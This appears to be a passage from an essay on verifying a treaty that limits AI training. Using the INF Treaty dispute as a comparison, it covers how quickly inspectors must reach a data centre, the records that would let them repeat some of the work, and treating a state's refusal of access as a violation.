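Inspectors need evidence that survives until they arrive. American officials rejected Russia's offer partly because an inspection of the missile would not have shown how far it could fly. A data centre may be easier to inspect if the operator has committed to records of its work, as in Cankaya's proposal, because inspectors could then repeat some of it. Without such records, a state could delete the model or move it elsewhere. If the chance of confirming a violation started at 95 per cent and fell by five points a week, inspectors would have to arrive within three weeks to have at least an 80 per cent chance.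 Daley wants a rapid challenge process because a treaty that detects a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model gives no warning.

The accused state may also refuse to let inspectors in. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could summon Russia to a special commission, and did so in 2016 and 2017. Russia had to attend, but the two sides reached no agreement. A treaty on AI training would have to give inspectors a right of access and treat refusal as a violation in itself.

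Kubiak suggested resolving the INF dispute through mutual inspections, in which NATO would also show that its missile-defence launchers were harmless. If Russia had declined, she argued, the allies could have shown that Moscow was the side abandoning arms control. Every government can see a refusal without trusting anyone's classifier. If governments punished 75 per cent of refusals, a detector that caught 90 per cent of violations would give a P of 0.675, just enough to deter a state that planned to refuse. But an innocent state may refuse to protect military work in the same building, and governments that know this will hesitate to punish a refusal.
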